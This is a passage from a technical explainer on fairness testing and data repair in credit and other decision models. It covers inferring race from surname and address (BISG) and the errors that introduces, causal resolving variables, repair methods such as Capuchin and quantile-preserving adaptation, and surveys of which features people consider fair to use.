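Discrimination can also affect the outcome. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the recorded outcomes come from a discriminatory process, a model that is fair when judged against those records may not be fair when judged against people's true creditworthiness. For example, suppose a lender has long charged higher interest in neighbourhoods with many Black residents, and some borrowers default because of the higher payments. Both Black and white borrowers in those neighbourhoods will then default more often than borrowers of the same race elsewhere. The lender's own pricing will have made neighbourhood predict default within each race, so neighbourhood will not count as a pure proxy.

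Lenders also observe repayment only for the people they approved, a problem that Hurlin and colleagues call selective labels. If a lender used to approve only women with exceptionally strong applications, the women in its records may repay better than women applicants in general. This changes the estimated effect of sex, γ, which changes the size and possibly the direction of every coefficient shift. A larger sample of approved loans wouldn't correct the error, because the rejected women would still be missing.

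## Testing when group membership is inferred

All the tests so far require knowing which group each person belongs to. Many firms lack this information because the law restricts asking for it, as it generally does for US loans other than mortgages, or because few people answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. Firms and regulators therefore often guess people's race from other records. Many authors call this guess a proxy, but "inferred group label" avoids confusion with features that reveal the group.

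### Combining surname and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted it to check auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders, and the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains how the agency builds the labels. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

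P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every group r′. P(r | s) is the group's share of people with that surname, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that area.

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is

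(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67

The address raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 0.4 to 0.67. An analyst can count the applicant in both groups, with a weight of two-thirds in the Black group and one-third in the white group, or label the applicant Black.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. BISG also needs a table of surnames by race, which exists in few settings. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that works from lists of names instead. A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names.

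### Why uncertain labels make proxies look weaker

Sharma shows what happens when an analyst runs the distributional proxy test with probabilities in place of true labels. Suppose the inferred probability averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. In a region of a feature where 95% of people truly belong to the group, the average is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

With a threshold of 0.95, the analyst would miss this proxy. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to the value that a true proxy should reach. If μ₁ is the average inferred probability for members and μ₀ the average for others, the threshold T becomes

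Tμ₁ + (1 − T)μ₀

The threshold needs a larger correction when the group labels are less accurate. For a group that makes up 20% of people, with μ₁ = 0.6 and μ₀ = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.51.

Other statistics shrink as well. If the probabilities are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the feature, weighting people by these probabilities multiplies both the difference in group means and the KS distance by μ₁ − μ₀. In the last example, a KS distance of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. The coefficient-shift test also becomes less sensitive, because adding an inaccurate S to a regression removes only part of the effect of S. If the statistics for every feature shrank by the same factor, the analyst could still rank features correctly and would only need a lower cut-off.

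### Correcting the estimate by regression

Instead of lowering the cut-off, an analyst can correct the estimated difference between the groups. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 40% of group S = 0 and 60% of group S = 1 own their home. Half of all people have surnames whose bearers are 80% S = 0, and the other half have surnames whose bearers are 20% S = 0. Home ownership is then 44% among people with the first kind of surname and 56% among people with the second.

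Weighting people by their probabilities gives ownership rates of 46.4% for S = 0 and 53.6% for S = 1, a gap of 7.2 points instead of the true 20. If these were loan approval rates, the disparate impact ratio would appear to be 0.87 instead of 0.67. But regressing ownership on the probability of belonging to S = 0 recovers the true gap. Ownership falls by 12 points as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which implies a fall of 20 points from 0 to 1.

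*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proves that this regression gives the correct approval rates if the probabilities are accurate and surname and address are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the paper's approach reduced the typical error in the Black–white disparate impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The regression may not explain the whole improvement, because the starting probabilities also changed.

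McCartan, Fisher and their colleagues used BIRDiE, a Bayesian method that also relies on surnames, to estimate racial differences in party registration in North Carolina, and it reduced error by up to 84%.

### Testing postcode against labels built from postcode

These corrections fail if the label errors depend on the feature, and postcode is the clearest case. Suppose a lender infers race from address alone, and the census records a postcode as 70% Black. Every applicant from there gets a 0.7 probability of being Black, so the inferred share matches the census figure even if none of them is Black. Adding surnames makes the labels less dependent on address, but the test is still partly circular. The same problem affects other features that vary by neighbourhood, such as house value.

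Fisher and colleagues suggest inferring race from surname alone when an area might affect loan approval directly. An analyst could also use the surname probabilities to test postcode, by regressing an indicator for living in the postcode on them, as in the home ownership example. This requires surname and address to be unrelated among people of the same race, which BISG already assumes. The estimates would be less precise, especially for small postcodes.

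### Comparing inferred and self-reported race

North Carolina's voter records include self-reported race, so researchers can use them to measure the effect of errors in inferred race. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) combined records for 1.85 million voters in 100 zip codes with average car insurance premiums. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they varied only by zip code, age and gender. They assigned each voter the most likely race according to BIFSG.

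The labels were right for 81% of voters. Of the people labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but the labels identified only 65% of those who had reported being Black.

Xin and colleagues then compared each group's average monthly premium with that of white voters. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, they also assigned each voter the average premium for their self-reported race and regrouped the voters by inferred race.

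| Group | Gap, self-reported race | Gap, mixing alone | Gap, inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing alone reduced every gap, because white voters labelled as members of another group brought that group's average down. But the actual gaps measured with inferred race were 14% too small for Asian voters and 29% too large for Black voters. Controlling for age and gender, and then also for the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, didn't remove the overstatement for Black voters. It was 31% with all the controls, while the gaps for the other groups were within six cents of the correct figures.

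A small example shows how errors in inferred race can exaggerate a price gap. In one postcode, 80 people are Black, 20 are white and everyone pays $110. In another, 20 are Black, 80 are white and everyone pays $100. Black residents pay $6 more on average than white residents. If an analyst labels everyone with the majority race of their postcode, 80% of the labels are right, but the measured gap is $10. If the same share of labels were wrong at random, the measured gap would be only $3.60. The postcode-based labels widen the gap because price depends on postcode, and the labels match postcode more closely than race does.

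The North Carolina labels had the same tendency. For every 100 Black residents a zip code had above the number implied by the statewide share, the labels added about 22 more. For white residents, they added about 18.

Inferred labels can therefore change how features rank as well as how strong each one appears. An analyst choosing features to repair may overstate the racial gap in those that vary by neighbourhood and understate it in others. The insurance premiums are an extreme case because, for drivers of the same age and gender, they depend only on zip code.

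### Surnames that change at marriage

Label errors can also depend on marital status. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) studied more than 38 million voters in six states that record self-reported race. BIFSG correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women, compared with 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women, compared with 85.8% of Hispanic men. Many of the errors involved women who shared a surname with a partner of another race. These women made up 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women.

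In North Carolina, older voter files list earlier surnames for some of these women. Using the earlier surname raised the share classified correctly from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. A test of whether marital status reveals race would therefore need to allow for different error rates among married and unmarried women.

Surname-based corrections such as BIRDiE can fail for the same reason. Asian women who shared such a surname differed politically from other Asian women, so surname was related to party even within the same race. As a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party registration between Asian men and women. Dasanaike recommends using maiden names where records contain them. Where they don't, analysts can ignore a woman's surname if she shares it with her partner, but this makes individual labels less accurate.

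### Repairing a feature with inferred labels

Even if the analyst chooses the right features, repairing them requires knowing each person's group. A repair that gives a feature the same distribution in each inferred group can still leave it with different distributions in the true groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this with a counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, although they say the result is probably already folklore.

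Their example translates into whole numbers. Each true group has 100 members. The labels are right for everyone in S = 0 and for 80 people in S = 1, so they are 90% accurate overall. After a full repair based on the labels, people's values fall in these halves of the new range:

| Inferred group | True group | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | S = 1 | 40 | 40 |
| S = 0 | S = 1 | 0 | 20 |
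| S = 0 | S = 0 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a lender approves everyone in the upper half. It approves 40 of the 80 people with the inferred label S = 1 and 60 of the 120 with the inferred label S = 0, so the disparate impact ratio appears to be 1. But it approves 60 of the 100 people who actually belong to S = 1 and 40 of the 100 who actually belong to S = 0, so the true ratio is 0.67.

Designing the repair with true labels doesn't solve the problem if the lender has to infer each new applicant's group. In a second example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group S = 0 and from 50 to 100 in group S = 1. A full repair moves both groups to the range 25 to 100, and a cut-off of 62.5 would then approve half of each. But if the lender guesses that everyone with a score above 50 belongs to S = 1, half of S = 0 receives the wrong repair. A member of S = 0 with a score of 70, for example, gets 55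 instead of 77.5. The lender then approves 25% of S = 0 and 50% of S = 1, the same rates as a cut-off of 75 on the original scores.

### Collecting self-reported labels

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of people which group they belong to, where the law allows it. The analyst can use the answers to estimate μ₁ and μ₀ and check whether the label errors vary with each feature. If the sample is large enough, the analyst can choose features by running the tests on the sample alone.

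Checking inferred labels requires a large sample when the group is small. Suppose the labels correctly identify about 60% of a group's members. Estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 370 members. If the group makes up 5% of customers, the sample must include about 7,400 customers.

Survey volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample. When LinkedIn tried to adjust for who had chosen to answer its survey, Osoba and colleagues found that the estimates were correct in direction but their size was hard to get right.

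### Using a trusted third party

Xin and colleagues also point to trusted third parties, an approach that UK government work has emphasised. A third party could hold people's self-reported race, link it to a firm's records and return only group statistics. Those statistics would be enough for choosing features, but if the third party returned repaired values for each person, a firm that kept the original values could infer each person's group.

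LinkedIn built a system that keeps race data separate without an outside organisation. One team holds race probabilities and another holds the results of the model under test. Encryption lets them match members and add up results by group, and they decrypt only the totals. The system protects privacy, but it uses BISG, so label errors remain. It also deletes the individual race data after each test, so LinkedIn couldn't use them to repair anyone's records.

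### Reporting bounds

If no reliable labels are available, an analyst can still report the range of results that the data allow. Suppose a firm knows how many of its customers own their home in each of two postcodes, and takes each group's share from the census:

| Postcode | Customers in S = 0 | Customers in S = 1 | Home owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 10 | 90 | 60 |

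In the first postcode, at least 20 of the 30 owners must belong to S = 0, because only 10 customers belong to S = 1. In the second, between 0 and 10 owners belong to S = 0. Home ownership is therefore between 20% and 40% in S = 0 and between 50% and 70% in S = 1. If the census shares also describe the firm's customers, the firm can conclude that home ownership differs between the groups without guessing anyone's race. If the postcodes were 60% and 40% S = 0, ownership in that group could be between 0% and 70%, and the firm could not tell which group had the higher rate.

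In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a model's decisions. They search for every joint distribution of the features and the protected attribute that fits both the firm's data and public data, and calculate the disparate impact ratio for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the true ratio always fell between the lowest and highest of these ratios. The average of the possible ratios was too low by a mean of only 0.01 across the cases, but its error had a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would be a poor estimate for any one firm. They tried the method with only three yes/no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as more are added.

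## Deciding which group differences to leave in the data

Tests can show that a feature differs between groups, and even that it predicts the outcome within each group. They can't show whether a model should use the difference. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, explain that women tended to apply to departments with lower acceptance rates, and that within departments there was a slight bias in women's favour. Invented numbers show how such a gap arises:

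| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Department B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Each department treats men and women alike, yet the overall disparate impact ratio is 0.54. Department choice accounts for the whole gap, and any association test would flag department as a proxy, with a Cramér's V of 0.6. Whether to repair this feature depends on why men and women choose different departments. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, suggest leaving such a difference alone if everyone is free to choose a department. But the table would look the same if advisers had steered women away from department A.

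### Causal graphs and resolving variables

A causal graph can set out such explanations, using arrows to show how variables affect one another. The arrows may not form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another is also a claim that the first has no direct effect on the second.

Salimi and colleagues give a small graph for college admissions:

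- gender → department → admission
- gender → hobbies → admission
- hobbies → department

There is no arrow from gender to admission because the admissions office doesn't see applicants' gender. Gender can still affect admission through department, through hobbies, or through hobbies and then department.

The graph also helps to predict what would happen if someone changed a variable. Suppose half of all applicants play chess, but 80% of those who apply to computer science do. If computer science admits 60% of chess players and 20% of others, it admits 52% of its applicants. If everyone had to apply there, only half of its applicants would play chess, and it would admit 40%. To calculate the 40%, we delete the arrows into department, because applicants no longer choose their department, and keep the rest of the graph.

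A resolving variable is one through which the effect of the protected attribute S, here gender, is acceptable. If the modeller treats department as a resolving variable but not hobbies, every path from gender to admission through department is acceptable, even if it passes through hobbies first, but the path through hobbies directly to admission is not.

Whether an effect of S is acceptable is a moral judgement that can change with the task. Plečko and Meinshausen would consider treating physical strength as resolving when an employer hires for a physical job, but not when a college recruits students for athletics training. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) makes the same point about educational and psychological tests, where the choice of permissible paths must suit the test's intended use.

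*Causal Humility* (2026) separates disagreement about whether a causal path is legitimate from uncertainty about the causal graph. Better data might settle whether gender affects hobbies, but not whether a college may reward hobbies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a causal graph as representing a worldview, and says one benefit of drawing one is that people have to state their assumptions.

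### Why rates within departments can mislead

It is tempting to skip the graph and simply compare men and women within each department. Salimi and colleagues invented two colleges to show when simple comparisons fail. Per 100 men and 100 women, their percentages imply these numbers:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| College I, department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
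| College II, department A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| College II, department B | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Both departments at College I select applicants by hobbies that differ between men and women. This unfairness shows up in the admission rates within each department, but not in the overall rate, which is 32% for each sex.

College II admits all qualified applicants, who make up half of the men and half of the women. Yet men have a higher admission rate in both departments, because qualified women mostly apply to department A, while most men apply to department B whether or not they are qualified. If everyone applied to the same department, it would admit 50% of each sex. An analyst who compared men and women only within each department would wrongly suspect discrimination. With a record of qualifications as well, the analyst would find no gap between equally qualified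 men and women.

### Capuchin: adding and deleting rows

Salimi and colleagues built a repair system called Capuchin that needs a list of resolving variables, which they call admissible, but no causal graph. All other variables are treated as inadmissible. The system adds and deletes rows until, among people with the same admissible values, the outcome is independent of the protected attribute S and of the inadmissible variables. It doesn't change the values in the rows it keeps.

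For example, suppose department is admissible and playing chess is not, and that one department admits 60 of its 100 applicants:

| | Admitted, original | Rejected, original | Admitted, repaired | Rejected, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | 45 | 15 | 36 | 24 |
| Others | 15 | 25 | 24 | 16 |

After the repair, both chess players and others have a 60% chance of admission. This simplest version of the repair doesn't change how many people play chess or how many are admitted. Other versions try to add and delete as few rows as possible, which is computationally hard in general. In each version, departments may still differ in how many people they admit, and men and women may still apply to different departments. A model trained on the repaired data can therefore reproduce the gap in the first admissions table.

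Salimi and colleagues prove that the result is fair in the sense that changing the protected attribute S doesn't change the distribution of the model's decisions if we hold fixed the admissible variables and any others we choose. The proof assumes that the model closely reproduces the patterns in the repaired data and uses all the admissible variables. If a developer drops department from the model, chess could again influence decisions by acting as a proxy for department.

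Every unlisted variable counts as inadmissible, so an omission can be harmful. If a college forgot to list qualifications, qualified and unqualified applicants to the same department would have the same chance of admission in the repaired data.

For the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues listed education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible. They left out marital status, partly because the income column gives household income for married people and the data contain more married men than married women. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same admissible values. One repair removed almost half of this discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

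Deleting sex and marital status reduced discrimination about as much as the repairs did, but gave lower accuracy. Salimi and colleagues explain that the repairs were more accurate because they were only approximate. After an exact repair, marital status would add nothing to a prediction that already used the admissible variables, so keeping it would not make a model more accurate.

Newer repair methods, including *CausalPre* (2025) and *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026), still use the same criterion for fairness.

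### Quantile-preserving adaptation: changing values along the graph

Plečko and Meinshausen's method changes people's recorded values and requires the causal graph. It takes one group as the baseline and adjusts the variables that S affects, in causal order. For each variable, it finds a person's percentile among members of their own group who have the same values for the variable's parents. It then gives the person the value at that percentile in the baseline group, using the adapted values of the parents. Resolving variables and variables that S doesn't affect keep their original values.

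In their main example, gender affects education and salary, and education affects salary. To add some numbers, suppose men average 14 years of education and women 13. The average salary, in thousands, is 10 plus twice the years of education for men, and 6 plus twice the years for women. The spread around these averages is the same for both. A woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 32 is average for a woman in both respects. With men as the baseline, her record changes as follows:

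| | Education | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 32 |
| Adapted, no resolving variables | 14 | 38 |
| Adapted, education resolving | 13 | 36 |

If education is resolving, her salary rises by 4, the gap between men and women with the same education. If it isn't, her salary rises by a further 2 because her adapted record has an extra year of education.

The claim that this woman would have earned 38 as a man depends on the untestable assumption that she would have kept her percentile. If that assumption is false but the graph is right, the method still removes the differences between the groups' distributions, except those that arise through resolving variables.

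The choice of baseline group is somewhat arbitrary, but it can affect everyone's predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen note that a model of reoffending will predict fewer offences if the baseline is white defendants than if it is Black defendants. With categorical features, the method can also give people with identical records different adapted records. Suppose 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have a qualification. To equalise the rates, the method must randomly choose one in six of the people in the second group who lack the qualification and record them as having it.

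The list of resolving variables determines the kind of fairness the method achieves. If the list is empty, the method achieves statistical parity. If the list contains every feature, the method leaves the features unchanged, and a good model will be calibrated, so a predicted probability of 70% is equally accurate for both groups. In a simulation with five features, adding them to the list one at a time increased both the model's AUC and the gap between the groups' favourable-outcome rates.

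Accepting group differences in one variable can also mean accepting differences in the variables it affects. In another simulation, one feature differed between the groups only because a second feature affected it. Once the second feature was on the list of resolving variables, adding the first had almost no effect.

### Optimal transport within levels of an unprotected variable

In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) use the Wasserstein barycentre but repair the data separately for each level of an unprotected variable U, such as whether someone went to college. They aim to give each feature the same distribution in both groups within each level. The method doesn't change U itself.

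For example, suppose 60% of men and 40% of women are graduates, and everyone of the same sex and education has the same income, in thousands:

| | Men, original | Women, original | Men, repaired | Women, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Non-graduates | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | 42 | 28 | 37 | 33 |

The repair equalizes incomes only between men and women with the same education, which reduces the overall income gap from 14 to 4. A gap remains because more men than women are graduates, so a lender that uses the repaired incomes may still approve more men.

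This repair changes every income by 5. A repair that ignored education would remove the whole gap but change incomes by 7 on average. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, also argue that conditional repair requires smaller changes to the data, because it leaves "explainable" differences in place.

In a test on the Adult data, the first version of the method repaired age and weekly working hours. The repair was designed on 10,000 records and then applied to another 35,222. In those other records, the measured difference between men and women within education levels fell by 72% for working hours and 43% for age. The method repaired each feature separately, so combinations of features could still reveal a person's sex.

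Using more variables in place of U soon leaves too little data in each group. Ten yes/no variables would divide people into 1,024 levels, each containing two groups to compare. In a later paper, Langbridge and colleagues address small groups by collecting records for each one until further records barely change the estimated distribution.

### The gap that a resolving variable can let through

Accepting a variable as resolving can leave a group difference in the data that the variable didn't cause. Plečko and Meinshausen show this with a resolving variable that has no effect on the outcome Y.

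Suppose the groups are the same size, the advantaged group's average income is 2 units higher, and each extra unit of income raises repayment by half a unit. The advantaged group then repays 1 unit more on average. Golf has no effect on repayment, but 80% of the advantaged group and 20% of the other group play it. A lender labels golf as resolving and repairs income, but leaves the repayment records unchanged.

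Before the repair, a model would give golf no weight, because income already explains the difference in repayment. After the repair, members of the advantaged group repay 1 more than other people with the same recorded income. Since 80% of golfers and 20% of non-golfers belong to that group, golfers repay 0.6 more than non-golfers with the same repaired income. A linear model will therefore add 0.6 to golfers' predictions, creating a gap between the groups of

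0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36

More than a third of the original gap has returned through a variable unrelated to repayment. If 95% of one group and 5% of the other played golf, the gap would be 0.81.

The model still passes the usual test for resolving variables, because changing someone's group while holding golf fixed doesn't change their prediction. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore also require that the gap in predictions be no larger than the gap in outcomes that the resolving variables cause. In this example, that limit is 0.

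They offer two ways to meet it. Developers can adapt the outcomes as well as the features, so that the repayment records no longer reflect unequal incomes. Alternatively, they can train the model on the original data, where golf gets no weight, and use adapted features only when making predictions. Developers should not train a model on adapted features and original outcomes.

But that happens when someone repairs a few features and passes the data on for training, as in the rank-based method of Feldman and colleagues. Capuchin's simplest repair has the same weakness because it preserves the association between the admissible variables and the outcome. If golf were the only admissible variable here, the gap would again be 0.36. Before accepting a variable, developers should therefore ask both whether it affects the outcome and whether the group difference is legitimate.

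### Legitimate differences and past injustice

Researchers who develop these methods disagree about how much of the difference between groups should remain. Langbridge and colleagues call unequal access to education "structural" unfairness and write, with regret, that repairing it is outside their scope. They aim only to remove group differences among people with the same level of education. Salimi and colleagues likewise accept the effects of gender on income through education and occupation, as is common practice.

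One argument for leaving some group differences in the data is that changing a record doesn't change a person's circumstances. If a lender repairs applicants' debt ratios, the applicants still have the same debts. A lender that ignores a real difference in debt may approve loans that some people can't repay.

The opposing view is that an apparently legitimate variable can be the result of past injustice. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, propose repairing data towards a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other variables. In this world the groups have equal rates of favourable outcomes, so several definitions of fairness that usually conflict can hold at once. They say this is justified if the real differences between groups come entirely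 from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

Leininger and colleagues tried the approach on 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The researchers assumed that race affected the loan amount, its purpose, the debt ratio and the lender's decision, and removed all these effects. One of the two methods they used was quantile-preserving adaptation.

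| Data | Gap in predicted approval rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Quantile-preserving adaptation | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| Second method | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

They conclude that fairness need not reduce accuracy. But the methods change the outcomes as well as the features, so the AUCs for the adapted data measure how well a model predicts decisions in the imagined world. The data also record which loans lenders approved but not which borrowers repaid, so the results can't show whether the fairer model would lead to more defaults.

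Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that they chose, for their study, to treat every effect of race as unjust, and that some effects might be acceptable in other applications. They write that the question of which variables to treat as resolving is "not easily answered".

Researchers have made opposite choices about the number of prior offences in data on reoffending from Broward County, Florida. Salimi and colleagues treated it as admissible, though they recognised that race could influence it. Plečko and Meinshausen used no resolving variables and adapted it, reducing one man's count from 17 to 13.

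The reason for repairing a feature depends partly on whether injustice has distorted the record or changed the person's circumstances. If police search one group more often, its members will have more convictions for the same behaviour, and a repair may make the record more accurate. If discrimination in hiring has left a group with higher debts, the debt figures may already be accurate, and repairing them means deliberately making them less so. The case for repair then depends on whether the lender should bear some of the cost of correcting the injustice.

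Both explanations may apply to one variable. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest extending their method so that a modeller can accept some of the arrows into a variable and reject others. In the admissions example, a college could then keep differences in department choice that come from students' interests and remove those that come from biased advice, if its data let it tell the two apart.

### Partly known graphs

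Methods that require a causal graph can fail if the graph is wrong, and data alone often isn't enough to determine which graph is right. For example, a correlation between two variables is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) proposes a way to train a fair model when only part of the graph is known. It sorts the variables into clusters and estimates the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests than estimating every arrow between variables. In a hiring example, the clusters are gender and nationality, physical test scores, medical results and education. The physical test scores are admissible because the job requires strength.

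Some connections between clusters may still have no known direction. The method therefore lists the sets of clusters that an analyst might have to control for when estimating the effect of S on the predictions. During training, it estimates the unfairness using each set and adds a penalty based on the largest estimate.

If the assumptions hold, at least one set is correct for the true graph, so reducing the largest estimate to zero would eliminate the true unfairness, apart from estimation error. In practice, training balances the penalty against accuracy, so some unfairness usually remains. The guarantee also requires that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, that the arrows between clusters don't form a loop, and that the statistical relationships between clusters accurately reflect the graph. It doesn't help decide which variables are admissible.

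Chikahara compared the method with an unconstrained model on three real data sets. Lower unfairness scores are better:

| Data | AUC, unconstrained | AUC, new method | Unfairness, unconstrained | Unfairness, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| Online students | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

The new method's advantage over earlier methods for uncertain graphs varied by data set. On German Credit, the best earlier method had an unfairness score of 0.082. On Adult, two earlier methods scored 0.015, which is too close to the new method's 0.014 to distinguish, though the new method had a higher AUC. Nobody knows the true graphs for these data sets, so Chikahara calculated the unfairness scores using graphs from earlier research, and the scores may be wrong if those graphs are wrong.

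This method changes the training algorithm, so developers who control only the data can't use it. They could still borrow its idea of preparing for the worst case. If experts can't agree on the graph, developers could repair a copy of the data under each plausible version, train a trial model on each copy, and compare the remaining gaps. If the gaps are similar, the disagreement matters little for the repair. If they differ widely, the developers know which arrows most need investigating.

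## What sociologists and field experts contribute

Someone has to propose the rival causal graphs and judge which paths are acceptable, and the person preparing the data may know little about lending, medicine or policing. De-Diego and colleagues therefore recommend consulting sociologists and field experts, though they do not describe doing so in their own experiments. For the German Credit data, they counted borrowers aged 25 or under as young because the chance of obtaining credit was notably lower in that group, and repaired only the amount of credit.

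A panel could have asked questions about that column that can't be answered from the data. A sociologist might know whether young people borrow different amounts because they earn less, have less family wealth or buy different things. A loan officer could say whether the column records what the customer requested or what the bank agreed to lend. If the bank set the amount, the column already reflects the bank's opinion of the customer. Borrowers could describe what happens to someone who gets a smaller loan than they need, or no loan.

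*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) gives an example of a feature that may mean different things for different groups. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a questionnaire for people under federal supervision in the United States, counts being unmarried as a sign of a weak social network. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried may be more common among Black offenders, and so a poorer sign of social problems for them. The social network score did predict arrests better for white offenders than for Black offenders. A statistical test can detect that difference, but suggesting a reason for it takes some knowledge of family life.

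### Which features people consider fair

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of committing further crimes. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use each one in bail decisions. These are the answers of the 196 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks:

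| Feature | Fair (5–7) | Unfair (1–3) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
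| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

Agreement is 1 − H/ln 3, where H is the Shannon entropy of the respondents' answers ("fair", "neutral" or "unfair"). It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the three answers are equally common. The other 380 respondents, whose gender, education and politics roughly matched those of the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

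The survey also asked about eight properties of each feature, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether people can choose it. For some features, respondents largely agreed about relevance, reliability and privacy. They disagreed most about whether membership of a protected group can cause the feature and whether using it harms protected groups, the two properties connected with discrimination. Agreement on these two was below 0.2 for every feature.

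A single logistic regression used a person's eight ratings of a feature's properties to predict whether that person would call the feature fair. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways and disagree mainly about the properties, and evidence might settle some of those disagreements. If they are right, experts could resolve many disputes about fairness by supplying facts.

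That inference is open to doubt because each respondent gave both sets of ratings, and someone who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason. Asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but they may have disliked a feature before anyone asked. In *Explaining Models* (2019), another study of fairness judgements, participants again disagreed about using race, age and juvenile offences. Their comments suggested that they also weighed properties such as relevance and choice differently.

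*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reused the bail questions with 329 people and eight features to examine how judgements relate to respondents' characteristics. If background does shape these judgements, a panel of similar people could agree on a feature that people from other backgrounds might judge differently.

Popular approval is a poor guide to which features need repair. The two properties connected with discrimination did not significantly help predict whether people called a feature fair, so most respondents were probably not thinking about group differences. Almost everyone accepted the use of a defendant's own criminal history, although it differs between racial groups. People do react when a feature directly identifies a person's group. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review that found six studies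 of input features, reports that respondents considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health.

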